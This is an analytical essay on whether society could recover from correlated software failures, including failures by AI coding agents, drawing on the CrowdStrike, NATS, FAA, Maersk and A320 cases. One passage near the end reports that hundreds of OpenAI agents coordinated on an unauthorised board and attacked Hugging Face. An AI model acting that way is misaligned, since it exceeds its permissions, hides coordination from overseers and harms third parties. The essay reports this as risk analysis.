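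The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a test case for the recoverability argument. Leveson and Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), describe six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had a related software fault, but it also had independent protective circuits, so the fault blew fuses and hurt nobody. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

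Many industrial plants have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controller, that shuts the plant down if the main controls let it become dangerous. Engineers grade these systems by how often they fail when needed. A common grade allows between one failure in 100 and one in 1,000. Suppose one bad update triggers a dangerous command at 10,000 plants, and each safety system has a one in 200 chance of failing. About 50 plants would be damaged.

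If 5% of the plants had also let the update into their safety system, and it disabled the system there, all 500 of those plants would suffer damage, along with about 48 of the rest. That is 11 times as many as if the update had stayed out of every safety system. This is the same common-mode problem as before, but here it puts machinery and lives at risk.

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The safety controllers registered a fault and safely shut the plant down. The sceptic can fairly count this as a success, but it also shows that attackers can sometimes reach a separate safety system.

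Shutting a system down helps only if it has a safe state, a condition in which it can stop without hurting anyone. An aircraft on the ground is already in one, which is why the FAA could halt departures in January 2023, but an aircraft in flight has to land first. A chemical plant can often reach one by closing its valves and releasing pressure. If an aluminium smelter loses power, the metal in its pots begins to solidify within a few hours, and if a ventilator stops, the patient is in danger immediately.

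A state can also be safe for equipment but dangerous for people. When protection relays disconnect a power line, they save transformers that would take years to replace, but everyone downstream loses electricity. This is clearly the right choice if the outage lasts a few hours. In a long blackout, people would start to be harmed by the fourth route, so whether premise 5 of the recoverability argument holds would depend on how soon the grid could restart.

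### The Airbus A320 recall

The Airbus recall of November 2025 is some of the best evidence for the sceptic, because rolling back software removed a physical danger from thousands of aircraft within days. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark dropped its nose without a command from the pilots. Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) reports that the plane lost altitude sharply, injuring several passengers, and made an emergency landing in Florida. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European aviation regulator EASA, describes the event more mildly, as a "brief and limited loss of altitude" in an otherwise uneventful flight.

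Airbus identified a possible cause in a computer that helps control the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch an aircraft up or down. Intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data, a weakness EASA traces to a software update. In the worst case, the elevators could have moved on their own and stressed the aircraft beyond what its structure could bear.

On 28 November, regulators ordered airlines to return affected aircraft to the earlier version before their next flight with passengers. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December airlines had fewer than 100 left to modify (Airbus, 2025).

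Software alone could not fix every aircraft. Industry sources told Dawn that about two-thirds only needed the earlier software version restored. Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* says this would take about two hours, but that hundreds of others might need new hardware, with much longer delays. ch-aviation understood that the hardware fix applied to older aircraft. EASA's directive lists some of the affected computers as "non data loadable", which is probably why airlines had to replace them.

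The hardware problem was smaller than feared. ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* reports that the work went faster than expected, although some aircraft needed a longer process and the Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates until 8 December. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need work. The agency estimated three hours of labour for each of those 550, or about $140,000 in total, but had no estimate for the cost of parts.

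Airbus had several advantages that won't exist in every failure. The previous version was known to be safe, aircraft on the ground could wait for it, and airlines already had mechanics who knew the computer. The warning also came from a flight that landed. Airlines still flew the faulty version for another 29 days before the recall. If the worst case had happened first, the rollback would have come too late for the people on that flight.

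### What would an unrecoverable outcome require?

Physical damage would have to be widespread to threaten a whole society. The failure would have to get past the protection and destroy equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers, at more sites than the remaining network could cover for. People would also have to be unable to keep essential services going during the repairs.

The number of sites that would have to fail to destabilise a grid depends heavily on which sites they are. CERT Polska says that losing the output of all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. But an unpublished analysis by the US energy regulator, FERC, found that losing nine critical substations on a hot day could black out the United States from coast to coast, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2014.

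The analysts were looking for the most damaging combination among about 55,000 substations. A fault that destroyed 1% of substations at random would have only about a 9% chance of hitting any of the nine they identified, but it would destroy about 550 substations, which could be disastrous in itself.

Destroying a transformer is also harder than disabling its controller. Usually something has to overload it while its protection relays aren't working. The two relays that failed in Poland left equipment less protected, but that would have caused damage only if an electrical fault had occurred before engineers replaced them. A faulty update that disabled the same model of relay across a country would be much more worrying, because lightning and fallen trees often cause electrical faults, and engineers might not notice the lost protection until a storm came.

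An accidental society-wide catastrophe by this route therefore looks unlikely. The most plausible version is a hidden defect in widely used protective equipment, followed by an ordinary event that the equipment should have protected against. Grid companies can reduce this risk by using relays from more than one manufacturer, updating them region by region over months, and testing that they still trip after each update.

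### Can coding agents reach industrial controls?

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published with eight other agencies across seven countries, gives guidance on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment. It advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, partly because they can invent false information.

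The guidance describes a plant's computers as layers, from sensors and controllers at the bottom to business networks at the top. Companies typically use predictive machine learning in the lower layers, for example to forecast when a pump will fail. They mostly use language models in the business layers, sometimes on data exported from the plant. This separation supports the sceptic, because an agent working on business tasks such as invoicing usually can't control the plant's equipment.

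CISA and its partners recommend that owners limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They also recommend that owners be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and that they send data out of the plant rather than give an AI system a permanent connection into it. These recommendations are voluntary. A plant's separation from outside systems can also be weaker than it looks. CERT Polska found that a network misconfiguration that contributed to the attack on the smaller heating plant was common among Polish organisations with similar systems.

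An agent can affect a plant it has no connection to, because a person can install the code it writes. Since 2024, Siemens has sold an AI assistant that writes programs for its industrial controllers. The guidance mainly covers AI that operates in or alongside a plant, with less on AI-written code that arrives in an ordinary update. It does advise owners to ask suppliers how they build AI into their products. Owners could also ask whether agents wrote any of a controller's firmware, who reviewed it, and whether the same model helped write the safety system.

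The most useful rule would bar any single update from reaching both the controls and the safety system. Many safety controllers already have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their program during normal operation. The switch works as well against an agent's mistake as against an attacker, provided that staff turn it back after maintenance.

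## Can people still run and repair the systems by hand?

The recoverability argument relies on two groups of people during an outage. Operators, such as nurses and air traffic controllers, have to run the service without its usual software, which limits the harm until the software is repaired (premise 5). Engineers have to understand the software well enough to repair it (premise 4). An organisation can keep one of these skills and lose the other. For example, a hospital's nurses may be able to chart on paper when nobody at the hospital knows why the records system has stopped.

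Two air traffic control failures in autumn 2026 tested the operators. Neither NATS nor the FAA has attributed its failure to AI.

### Fewer flights over Britain

On 8 September 2026, an old software defect corrupted data in the system NATS uses to track flights. According to Airways Magazine's *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect*, the corruption began with a valid request for a squawk, the code that lets controllers match an aircraft on radar to its flight plan. A more urgent message interrupted the request during the one millisecond when the system was updating a value.

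A safeguard designed to stop a serious fault from spreading then disconnected the flight data system from London Area Control, which handles high-altitude flights over England and Wales. According to NATS (2026), controllers could still see aircraft on radar and talk to the pilots, but they had lost some live flight data. Computers normally pass an aircraft from one control unit to the next, but controllers now had to agree each handover with the neighbouring unit themselves, using a procedure they had practised.

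This took more of their time, so NATS cut traffic to keep flights safe. It let fewer aircraft into each controller's block of airspace and limited or stopped departures. Airports then filled up with arriving aircraft, and some flights already in the air had to divert.

NATS handled 6,094 flights that day, or 76% of the roughly 8,000 forecast. That figure overstates how well the manual fallback performed, because it includes the hours when the software worked. If the 8,000 flights would have been spread evenly over 18 hours, and all the missing flights fell within an eight-hour period of restrictions, NATS would have handled about 46% of normal traffic in that period. If the restrictions lasted six hours, the share would be 29%. The real share was probably higher, since airlines also cancel flights after restrictions end, when aircraft and crews are in the wrong places.

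Engineers restored the flight data system within three and a half hours, but restrictions continued until the evening and airline schedules took several days to recover. Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* reports these findings from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses large computer failures. The centre advised the aviation industry to plan for capacity limits that last much longer than the outage.

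A simple calculation explains the long tail. If a manual fallback handles a share *f* of normal demand for *t* hours, it leaves a backlog of (1 − *f*) × *t* hours of normal work. If the restored service can then handle *c* times normal demand, clearing the backlog takes

(1 − *f*) × *t* / (*c* − 1)

hours. A service that runs at 40% for eight hours and then at 110% needs another 48 hours to catch up. Airlines can shorten this by cancelling flights. A hospital can cancel some operations, but it can't cancel births or heart attacks.

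NATS promised a full investigation report within 60 days. The final report of the regulator's independent review is planned for 8 March 2027, according to CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*. The review will also consider another disruption, on 21 September.

### An empty sky over the United States

The American failure began in the network that carries voice and data between air traffic control sites. On 13 November 2026, a contractor's router installation in El Dorado, Arkansas, flooded the network with messages. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the network became unstable at 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. The FAA stopped departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time and let flights resume at 8:15 p.m.

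About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began. Controllers brought them down safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked, and the FAA let critical military, police and emergency flights continue. Airlines then cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to Reuters figures cited by Travel Noire, though the stop did not cause all of those cancellations.

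The FAA had recently begun to introduce an AI-enhanced traffic tool called SMART, and some people suspected it was involved. Texas Public Radio reported the same day that the tool's maker denied any connection, and the FAA's later explanation concerns the router.

British controllers kept a reduced service going, while the FAA mostly kept aircraft on the ground, where they were safe. Both approaches worked, and the sceptic can fairly cite 3,500 safe landings. But controllers in both countries still had at least some radar and radio, so neither failure tested whether they could manage a sky full of aircraft without them. The loss of radio contact over New York in 1991 briefly tested this.

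### Closing the breakers by hand

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which did not involve AI, required more manual work. On 23 December the attackers took remote control of three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They also overwrote the firmware of devices that relayed commands, so operators couldn't close the breakers from the control room. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how the companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Customers had power again within six hours.

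The hack of Ukraine's power grid is one of the best cases for the sceptic, because staff restored electricity long before anyone had repaired the computers. But the six-hour figure leaves out the manual work that followed. *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (Zetter, 2016) reports that workers were still operating breakers by hand more than two months later. A company can do that only if it has enough people to send.

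Manual fallback also requires equipment that people can operate by hand. Zetter reported that many American control systems lacked the manual backup that the Ukrainian crews used. If engineers replace a hand-operated switch with one that only software can move, training people will not restore the manual fallback.

### How manual skill fades

In 2019, ransomware forced the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro to run some production lines by hand. The BBC reported that long-retired workers came back to help because they knew the old methods.

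That source of help runs out as people leave. If 8% of a workforce leaves each year, 43% of the people who worked before automation will remain after ten years, and 19% after twenty. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the operators of early automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running those plants manually, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have them.

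Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is about industrial plants, but two of its arguments apply widely. First, automation leaves people to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest, yet it removes the daily practice that would prepare them. Second, people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, because they can't keep up close attention for much more than half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators practise least.

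Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) have since measured some of this loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and looked only at examinations in which doctors worked without the tool. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

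The result is worrying because all 19 doctors were experienced and the fall came within months, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The clinics also did about 70% more examinations in total, with and without AI, so tired or hurried doctors could explain part of the fall. The study did not follow the doctors after they stopped using the tool, so it does not show how quickly they would regain the lost skill.

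Some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly good, even when they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising a failed instrument. The sample is small, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's concern. An operator may still be able to work the controls but be slow to understand what is happening.

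### Code that nobody on staff understands

Software engineers face a similar problem, recently named "comprehension debt", which is the gap between the code an organisation runs and the code that someone on its staff understands. Coding agents could widen this gap because they write code faster than people can read it.

Much of the public discussion is opinion. After the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, which Microsoft said was unrelated to AI, Hindustan Times quoted four technology executives whose companies sell security, cloud or AI services. All four thought the debt was real or growing, but none gave a measurement. Surveys add little evidence. Harness, which sells tools for releasing software safely, reported in 2025 that 67% of developers spent more time debugging AI-generated code, and 45% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey that year complained that debugging such code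 was time-consuming. Neither survey measured how long the work took, and developers often misjudge their own speed.

Two experiments offer better evidence, and they point in different directions.

In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a task with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill most needed in an outage. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

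Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who let it do the work, so the loss isn't inevitable. The experiment was small and tested people minutes after they first encountered a single library. It used a chat assistant and didn't test coding agents, which might leave users with even less understanding when they do the whole task.

The other experiment comes closer to measuring repair time. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues recruited 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended the resulting code without AI. They took about as long whether or not the first developer had used AI, and the quality of their work was similar.

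This supports the sceptic's case, because it suggests that AI-assisted code is not inherently harder for a stranger to change. But the first developers had guided the assistant through a small program, and the second group had plenty of time. An engineer in an outage may face a million lines that an agent wrote over a year with little review. Very little public data exists on how long companies take to repair AI-written code in real incidents, so nobody can say with much confidence whether it takes longer than repairing human-written code.

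Engineers also lack a full understanding of systems that people built. In his testimony on the American ground stop, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said the technician had tried and failed to install the same router on 21 October. When he returned on 13 November, he didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and he "ultimately forced it through", according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The change then flooded a backup copper line. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. On either account, the people changing the network did not know how it would respond. Sixty-eight earlier installations had caused no such trouble, according to a senator's question reported in AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.

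### When does the missing understanding matter?

Rollback is the sceptic's best answer to concerns about comprehension debt, because it works even if nobody understands the new code. Comprehension debt matters when rollback fails, as it did for Microsoft's three-month-old defect, or when the old version is also faulty.

Someone then has to find the fault, and reading all the code isn't practical. Ten engineers each carefully reading 400 lines an hour, ten hours a day, would need 25 days to read a million lines. Engineers instead use error messages and monitoring to narrow the search, perhaps to a few thousand lines, but this depends on somebody knowing how the parts fit together. A team that understands the overall design but has never read the faulty component is in a much better position than a team that understands neither.

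The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a programmer's knowledge of why the code has its present form, and which changes would fit it, can't be fully written down. He described a team that took over another group's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The new team had full documentation and could ask the original programmers for advice, but it still proposed changes that would have damaged the design. If Naur is right, the staff have never had this knowledge of code that an agent wrote and nobody studied.

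Open-source projects provide a rough test of whether newcomers can rebuild lost knowledge of a program. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. In 16% of them, all the main developers had left at some point. New main developers took over in 41% of those cases. So newcomers can learn an unfamiliar program, but most of these projects found no one to do it. A bank could pay people to take over its code, which volunteer projects usually can't, but it would have much less time.

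### Drills, rules and documents

Regular drills are the most direct way to keep manual skills. NATS's controllers had practised their fallback before September, which probably helped them keep a limited service going. Bainbridge pointed out, however, that trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of. Some drills should therefore leave staff unsure what has failed and which displays they can trust.

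Some regulators require practice. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight and flight without reliable airspeed readings. North American grid companies must train the field staff who would have unusual switching tasks after a blackout, but the minimum is two hours every two years, much less than a crew would need to become good at the work.

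Rules that require a plan are weaker than rules that require a level of performance. After NATS's 2023 failure, the independent review asked it to examine how to keep as much airspace open as possible in a serious disruption. CAA (2026) records that the regulator accepted NATS's evidence and closed the recommendation in June 2026. In September, NATS had to cut traffic heavily after another failure. This doesn't prove that the plan was bad, because the failure was a different one and cutting traffic may have been the only safe choice. But a regulator that only checks a plan can't know how much traffic, or how many patients, the staff could handle under it.

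A better rule would set a minimum level of service that staff must be able to provide by hand, and require tests to measure it. A hospital could run one ward on paper for a full shift twice a year, count the patients its staff treated safely, and report that as a share of the usual number. If the share fell from 70% to 50% over five years, the hospital would have clear evidence that its staff were becoming less able to work without computers. The tests would take staff time and slow care while they ran, so hospitals would need enough extra staff on hand to keep patients safe.

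Engineers could do something similar with code. A company could plant harmless faults in a test copy of its system, in both agent-written and human-written code, and time how long its staff take to find each one without AI. This would show which components nobody understands, and published results from several companies would provide the missing data on repair times.

Documentation shortens the search even if Naur is right that it can't replace a person's knowledge. Shailesh Dhuri, one of the executives in the Hindustan Times article, recommends making a named person accountable for each change an agent makes and recording the reasons for design choices. Naming a person is easy, but it only works if that person has time to read the change. An engineer accountable for 200 agent-written changes a week will probably understand very few of them.

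### Can people learn during the outage?

How much people can learn while the service is down depends on the job. Factory work can recover fairly quickly. Norsk Hydro's division for shaped aluminium products was at about half its normal output within days of the 2019 attack and at 70–80% after a week, although one of its units remained almost at a standstill. The improvement came partly from restored computers and partly from staff finding ways to work without them.

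A new American air traffic controller usually needs two years or more to qualify, and doctors and power-grid operators can't be trained in the middle of an emergency either. For these jobs, the skilled people available on the first day are nearly all there will be for the whole outage, apart from retirees and staff borrowed from elsewhere. Staff also tire and handle less work as the weeks go on, so manual capacity could fall during a long outage even if everyone's skill improved.

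Engineers can often diagnose a single fault in hours, as they did at Google and Microsoft, but both companies had people who already understood the rest of the system. An organisation without such people has to ask its supplier. NATS did so in 2023, and the CAA said the manufacturer's knowledge was "key to identifying the root cause".

Depending on outside knowledge also causes delays. L3Harris owns the network that failed in the American ground stop, and nearly three weeks later the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, was still complaining that the company had not supplied its logs. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been able to read them at its headquarters since 14 November. The FAA is a very large customer and a government agency. A small hospital would find it much harder to get its supplier's attention, particularly if the same failure had also hit the supplier's other customers.

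## What if many organisations need repair at the same time?

Organisations usually plan their recovery on the assumption that everyone else will still be operating. If the clinic booking app fails, its engineers expect the cloud host to answer support requests, the phone network to carry their calls, a contractor to send specialists, and a shop to have spare laptops. That is reasonable when only one organisation is in trouble. For example, Grigorev got his database back from AWS support, and NATS got its solution from the manufacturer.

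In a correlated failure, those who would normally help with repairs may be affected too, or may already be helping other victims. Suppose a repair contractor with 100 specialists has promised ten of them to each of 200 clients. In a normal year, two or three clients have an emergency at once and the contractor can help them all. If 50 call on the same morning, 40 have to wait. Premise 4 of the recoverability argument, that enough people and spare parts are available, can therefore be true for any one organisation but false when many need repair at once.

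### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a latent defect in ordinary code and data, not to the AI models that the sensor also contains. A sensor version from February 2024 accepted detection rules with 21 inputs but supplied only 20. The tests and the first few sets of rules allowed any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never checked it. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value for that input. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

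CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor itself in stages, starting with its own machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. It released the rules faster, with an automatic check but no staging. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike could withdraw the bad file, but a computer that crashed while starting up often couldn't download the correction. Someone had to apply the fix on each machine unless the organisation's administrators could automate it (TechRadar, *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*). Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and exchanged information with Google and AWS. It also released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick the day after the outage began (SecurityWeek).

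CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, with normal week-to-week variation of about 1%. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had been repaired was lower. Recovery was still fast for a fault that needed so much manual work.

Some organisations took much longer than others to recover. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights over five days and United nearly 1,500, according to Fortune (2024). Webster (2024) reports in *Southwest's crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta* that on the Monday after the outage, Delta cancelled 1,160 flights, while United, American and JetBlue together cancelled fewer than 200. Webster also reports that about 60% of Delta's critical applications ran on Windows.

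Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Flying's *IT Outage Cost Delta Air Lines $500 Million*. At 15 minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or two and a half days for 500 technicians working eight-hour shifts. But the disruption to Delta's crew-tracking system lasted nearly a week. Skift's *Delta’s Meltdown Enters Day 4 After IT Outage* reports that, according to Delta's chief executive, the system couldn't process the number of changes the outage caused. Pilots were in position and ready to fly, but some couldn't get into the system and it didn't recognise others.

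Estimates of the total cost vary widely. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, cites $5.4 billion from the analytics firm Parametrix and $1–3 billion from its competitor Cyence, whose best estimate was $1.7 billion. He prefers the lower figure, partly because insurers told him that total losses were not far above insured ones. But Delta put its own cost at $500 million, or 29% of Cyence's best estimate. That seems a lot for one airline, so the true total may be higher.

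CrowdStrike now sends its rules to a small group of machines first, then to larger and larger groups with a pause between them, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. This should keep the same failure from reaching millions of machines again.

Microsoft has concentrated on making repair quicker. Its Quick Machine Recovery tool lets a PC that can't start connect to Microsoft and download a fix. Microsoft leaves the tool off by default on the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, which many organisations use, so their administrators have to turn it on before an emergency. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, points out that the tool needs a working connection and a fix that Microsoft has already published, and that staff may still have to visit PCs with encrypted disks.

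*Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available* (Vargas, 2026) describes a newer tool that can return a PC to an earlier state within minutes, even before a fix is published. The PC stores snapshots of its earlier states on its own disk, so a failure that wiped the disk would destroy them too.

### Maersk, June 2017

The NotPetya attack, which did not involve AI, forced the shipping company Maersk to rebuild its computers rather than repair them. Maersk was one of 7,000 companies hit because they did business with Ukraine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. It lost its Windows PCs and servers, including those running Active Directory, the Microsoft system that keeps track of a company's users and computers. Its Linux machines, mainframes and storage network survived, so it had backups to restore from.

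Active Directory servers update one another over the network, and NotPetya reached them through the same network. Maersk found one undamaged copy of the directory. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, the officer, Powell, said the copy was offline in Lagos because of Nigeria's power cuts. He said Maersk was lucky and could not have recovered without it. Other accounts place the copy in Ghana.

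Maersk also had to compete for help. When its technology chief, Adam Banks, called Microsoft, chief executive Satya Nadella told him that his was not the first such call of the day. Microsoft could break NotPetya's encryption, but only one device at a time, which was too slow to be useful.

Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months. Supply Chain Dive reports that business volume fell by only 20% in the meantime, which is good evidence that manual fallback can keep a company running. But the ten days probably cover only the return of the core systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* lists just 2,000 laptops built between the fourth day and the ninth. Deloitte, whose consultants helped with the recovery, says the work took five weeks and included more than 60,000 laptops.

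Deloitte had people at Maersk within hours, and its team grew to more than 130, working in shifts around the clock. If 1,000 other victims had needed teams of that size, the total would have been more than 130,000 specialists.

### How long the queue could get

The calculations below are illustrative. Apart from the 8.5 million machines, the numbers are invented.

If each machine that CrowdStrike's update disabled took 15 minutes to repair, the work would total about 2.1 million hours. 100,000 technicians working eight hours a day could finish it in less than three days. The work would go quickly because the repair was simple and the same everywhere, so anyone with access to a machine and a page of instructions could do it.

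Now suppose 5,000 organisations each need ten specialists for 30 days to rebuild their systems. That is 1.5 million days of work. If only 20,000 people have the skills, they will be busy for 75 days. In general, if *N* organisations each need *k* specialists for *t* days, and *S* specialists are available, the last repair ends after about

*N* × *k* × *t* / *S*

days, or after *t* days if that is longer. The table assumes that the specialists work on 2,000 organisations at a time, and that those left over at the end get extra staff and finish sooner.

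| Organisations needing repair | Last one repaired | Average downtime | Total downtime, in organisation-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Day 30 | 30 days | 15,000 |
| 2,000 | Day 30 | 30 days | 60,000 |
| 5,000 | Day 75 | 51 days | 255,000 |
| 20,000 | Day 300 | 165 days | 3.3 million |

If no more than 2,000 organisations need repair, none has to wait for another. Beyond that, each additional organisation lengthens the queue. Increasing the number of victims tenfold, from 2,000 to 20,000, increases total downtime 55-fold.

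This limits what the sceptic can infer from past recoveries. If a failure hits fewer organisations than the specialists can handle, everyone recovers at normal speed, so the recovery doesn't show what would happen just above the limit. CrowdStrike's outage was far larger, but the repair was simple enough that most organisations didn't need specialists.

Companies can also lose their backups while they wait for help. If a company's backups expire after seven days and help takes 30 days to arrive, an automatic clean-up may delete the last good copy. Companies should suspend the deletion of backups as soon as a serious failure begins. If the repair needs a part such as a large transformer, which can take years to arrive, extra specialists won't shorten the wait.

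### What has to start first

Some services need each other to start. Suppose a login service keeps its accounts in a database, and the database accepts connections only after the login service has verified them. Nobody notices this loop while both are running, but if both stop, neither can start until an engineer finds a way to start one without the other.

Similar loops can connect separate organisations. A phone company's masts need electricity, and a power company's repair crews need phones. Batteries and generators break this loop for a while, but batteries run down and fuel deliveries may depend on a haulage firm whose software has also failed. Each company can test its own restart in a drill, but the drill won't reveal the loop if the other companies are still working normally.

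Services can also overload when all their clients reconnect at once, as happened inside Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Suppose a payments company can handle 1.2 times its normal traffic, and each returning client sends five times its usual amount while it catches up. The company can then admit only 24% of its clients at first, and it may fail again if it admits them all.

Backlogs of decisions are harder to clear than backlogs of messages. Southwest Airlines had a similar problem in December 2022, when storms rather than a software update disrupted its flights. Kathleen Bangs of the flight-tracking company FlightAware told Webster that Southwest's crew-scheduling system could never update its records while also scheduling the next day's crews. The airline cancelled nearly 17,000 flights in a little over a week. A company can avoid this by cancelling enough work to bring its records up to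 date, but a hospital can safely cancel much less.

### How coding agents could fail together

A widely used model becomes a greater risk if its supplier moves all its customers to a new version on the same day. A customer that releases its own code in stages may be unable to do the same with the model, much as CrowdStrike's customers could not stage its rule updates. Suppliers can release new models gradually, and customers can stay on a fixed version until they have tested the next one.

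Shared instruction files can cause the same mistake in agents built on different models. Companies that copied a template at different times will have different copies, but an agent that always fetches the latest version will receive a bad edit immediately.

Agents may also choose the same dependencies (the outside libraries and services that a program needs). If they keep recommending one popular library, a faulty update to it will reach more organisations than if programmers had made more varied choices, even if a person wrote the update without an agent.

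### Evidence that models fail alike

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave 37 models more than 12,000 questions, and all of them got the same 160 wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong answers to a question, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. The answer key may be wrong for some of those questions, and the models are now old.

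Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In one part of the study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a link between them. A hospital that used one of these models to check the other would have had a less independent check than it believed.

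Such figures leave out how often both models are wrong on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of questions where two models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. The score is about 7% if their errors are independent, and 60% if they always fail on the same questions.

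Whether agents fail on the same jobs matters most for repair capacity, because two agents that wreck a database in different ways both create work for specialists. Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents are therefore more relevant than the test questions.

Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part, out of some 1,200 that had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). These agents belonged to one company and could communicate, which agents at unrelated hospitals and banks normally can't do, and even so about 500 of them didn't join the attack. The incident is evidence that hundreds of agents can go wrong together, but weak evidence that separate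 organisations would have the same accident in the same week.

### Why a cluster might stay small

The sceptic's best reply is that several things have to line up. Suppose 100,000 organisations use agents built on one model. In a given month, a tenth of them set the agent a job with a particular hazard in it. The agent makes the mistake a quarter of the time, roughly as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and a fifth of the organisations have given it permission to change live data. The result is

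100,000 × 10% × 25% × 20% = 500

damaged organisations, well within the capacity of the 20,000 specialists. Many of the 500 would also have working backups and need no specialists at all. However, if a date or a change to a shared service exposed every organisation to the hazard in the same month, the 10% would become 100%, and the total would be 5,000.

Differences between organisations can prevent a failure from affecting some of them at all. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file and were unaffected. Differences in timing also help. If failures at the same 5,000 organisations were spread evenly over a year, they would occupy about 4,100 specialists at a time, and no organisation would have to wait for one.

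Victims can also share a fix. Suppose 24 of the 30 days are spent finding the cause and working out a repair. If the first organisations publish their fix on day 24, the others need only six days of work each, and the last repair ends on about day 39 instead of day 75. Sharing a fix worked after the CrowdStrike update because every machine had the same faulty file. It would work less well if agents had written thousands of different versions of a mistake, or if each organisation had lost different data.

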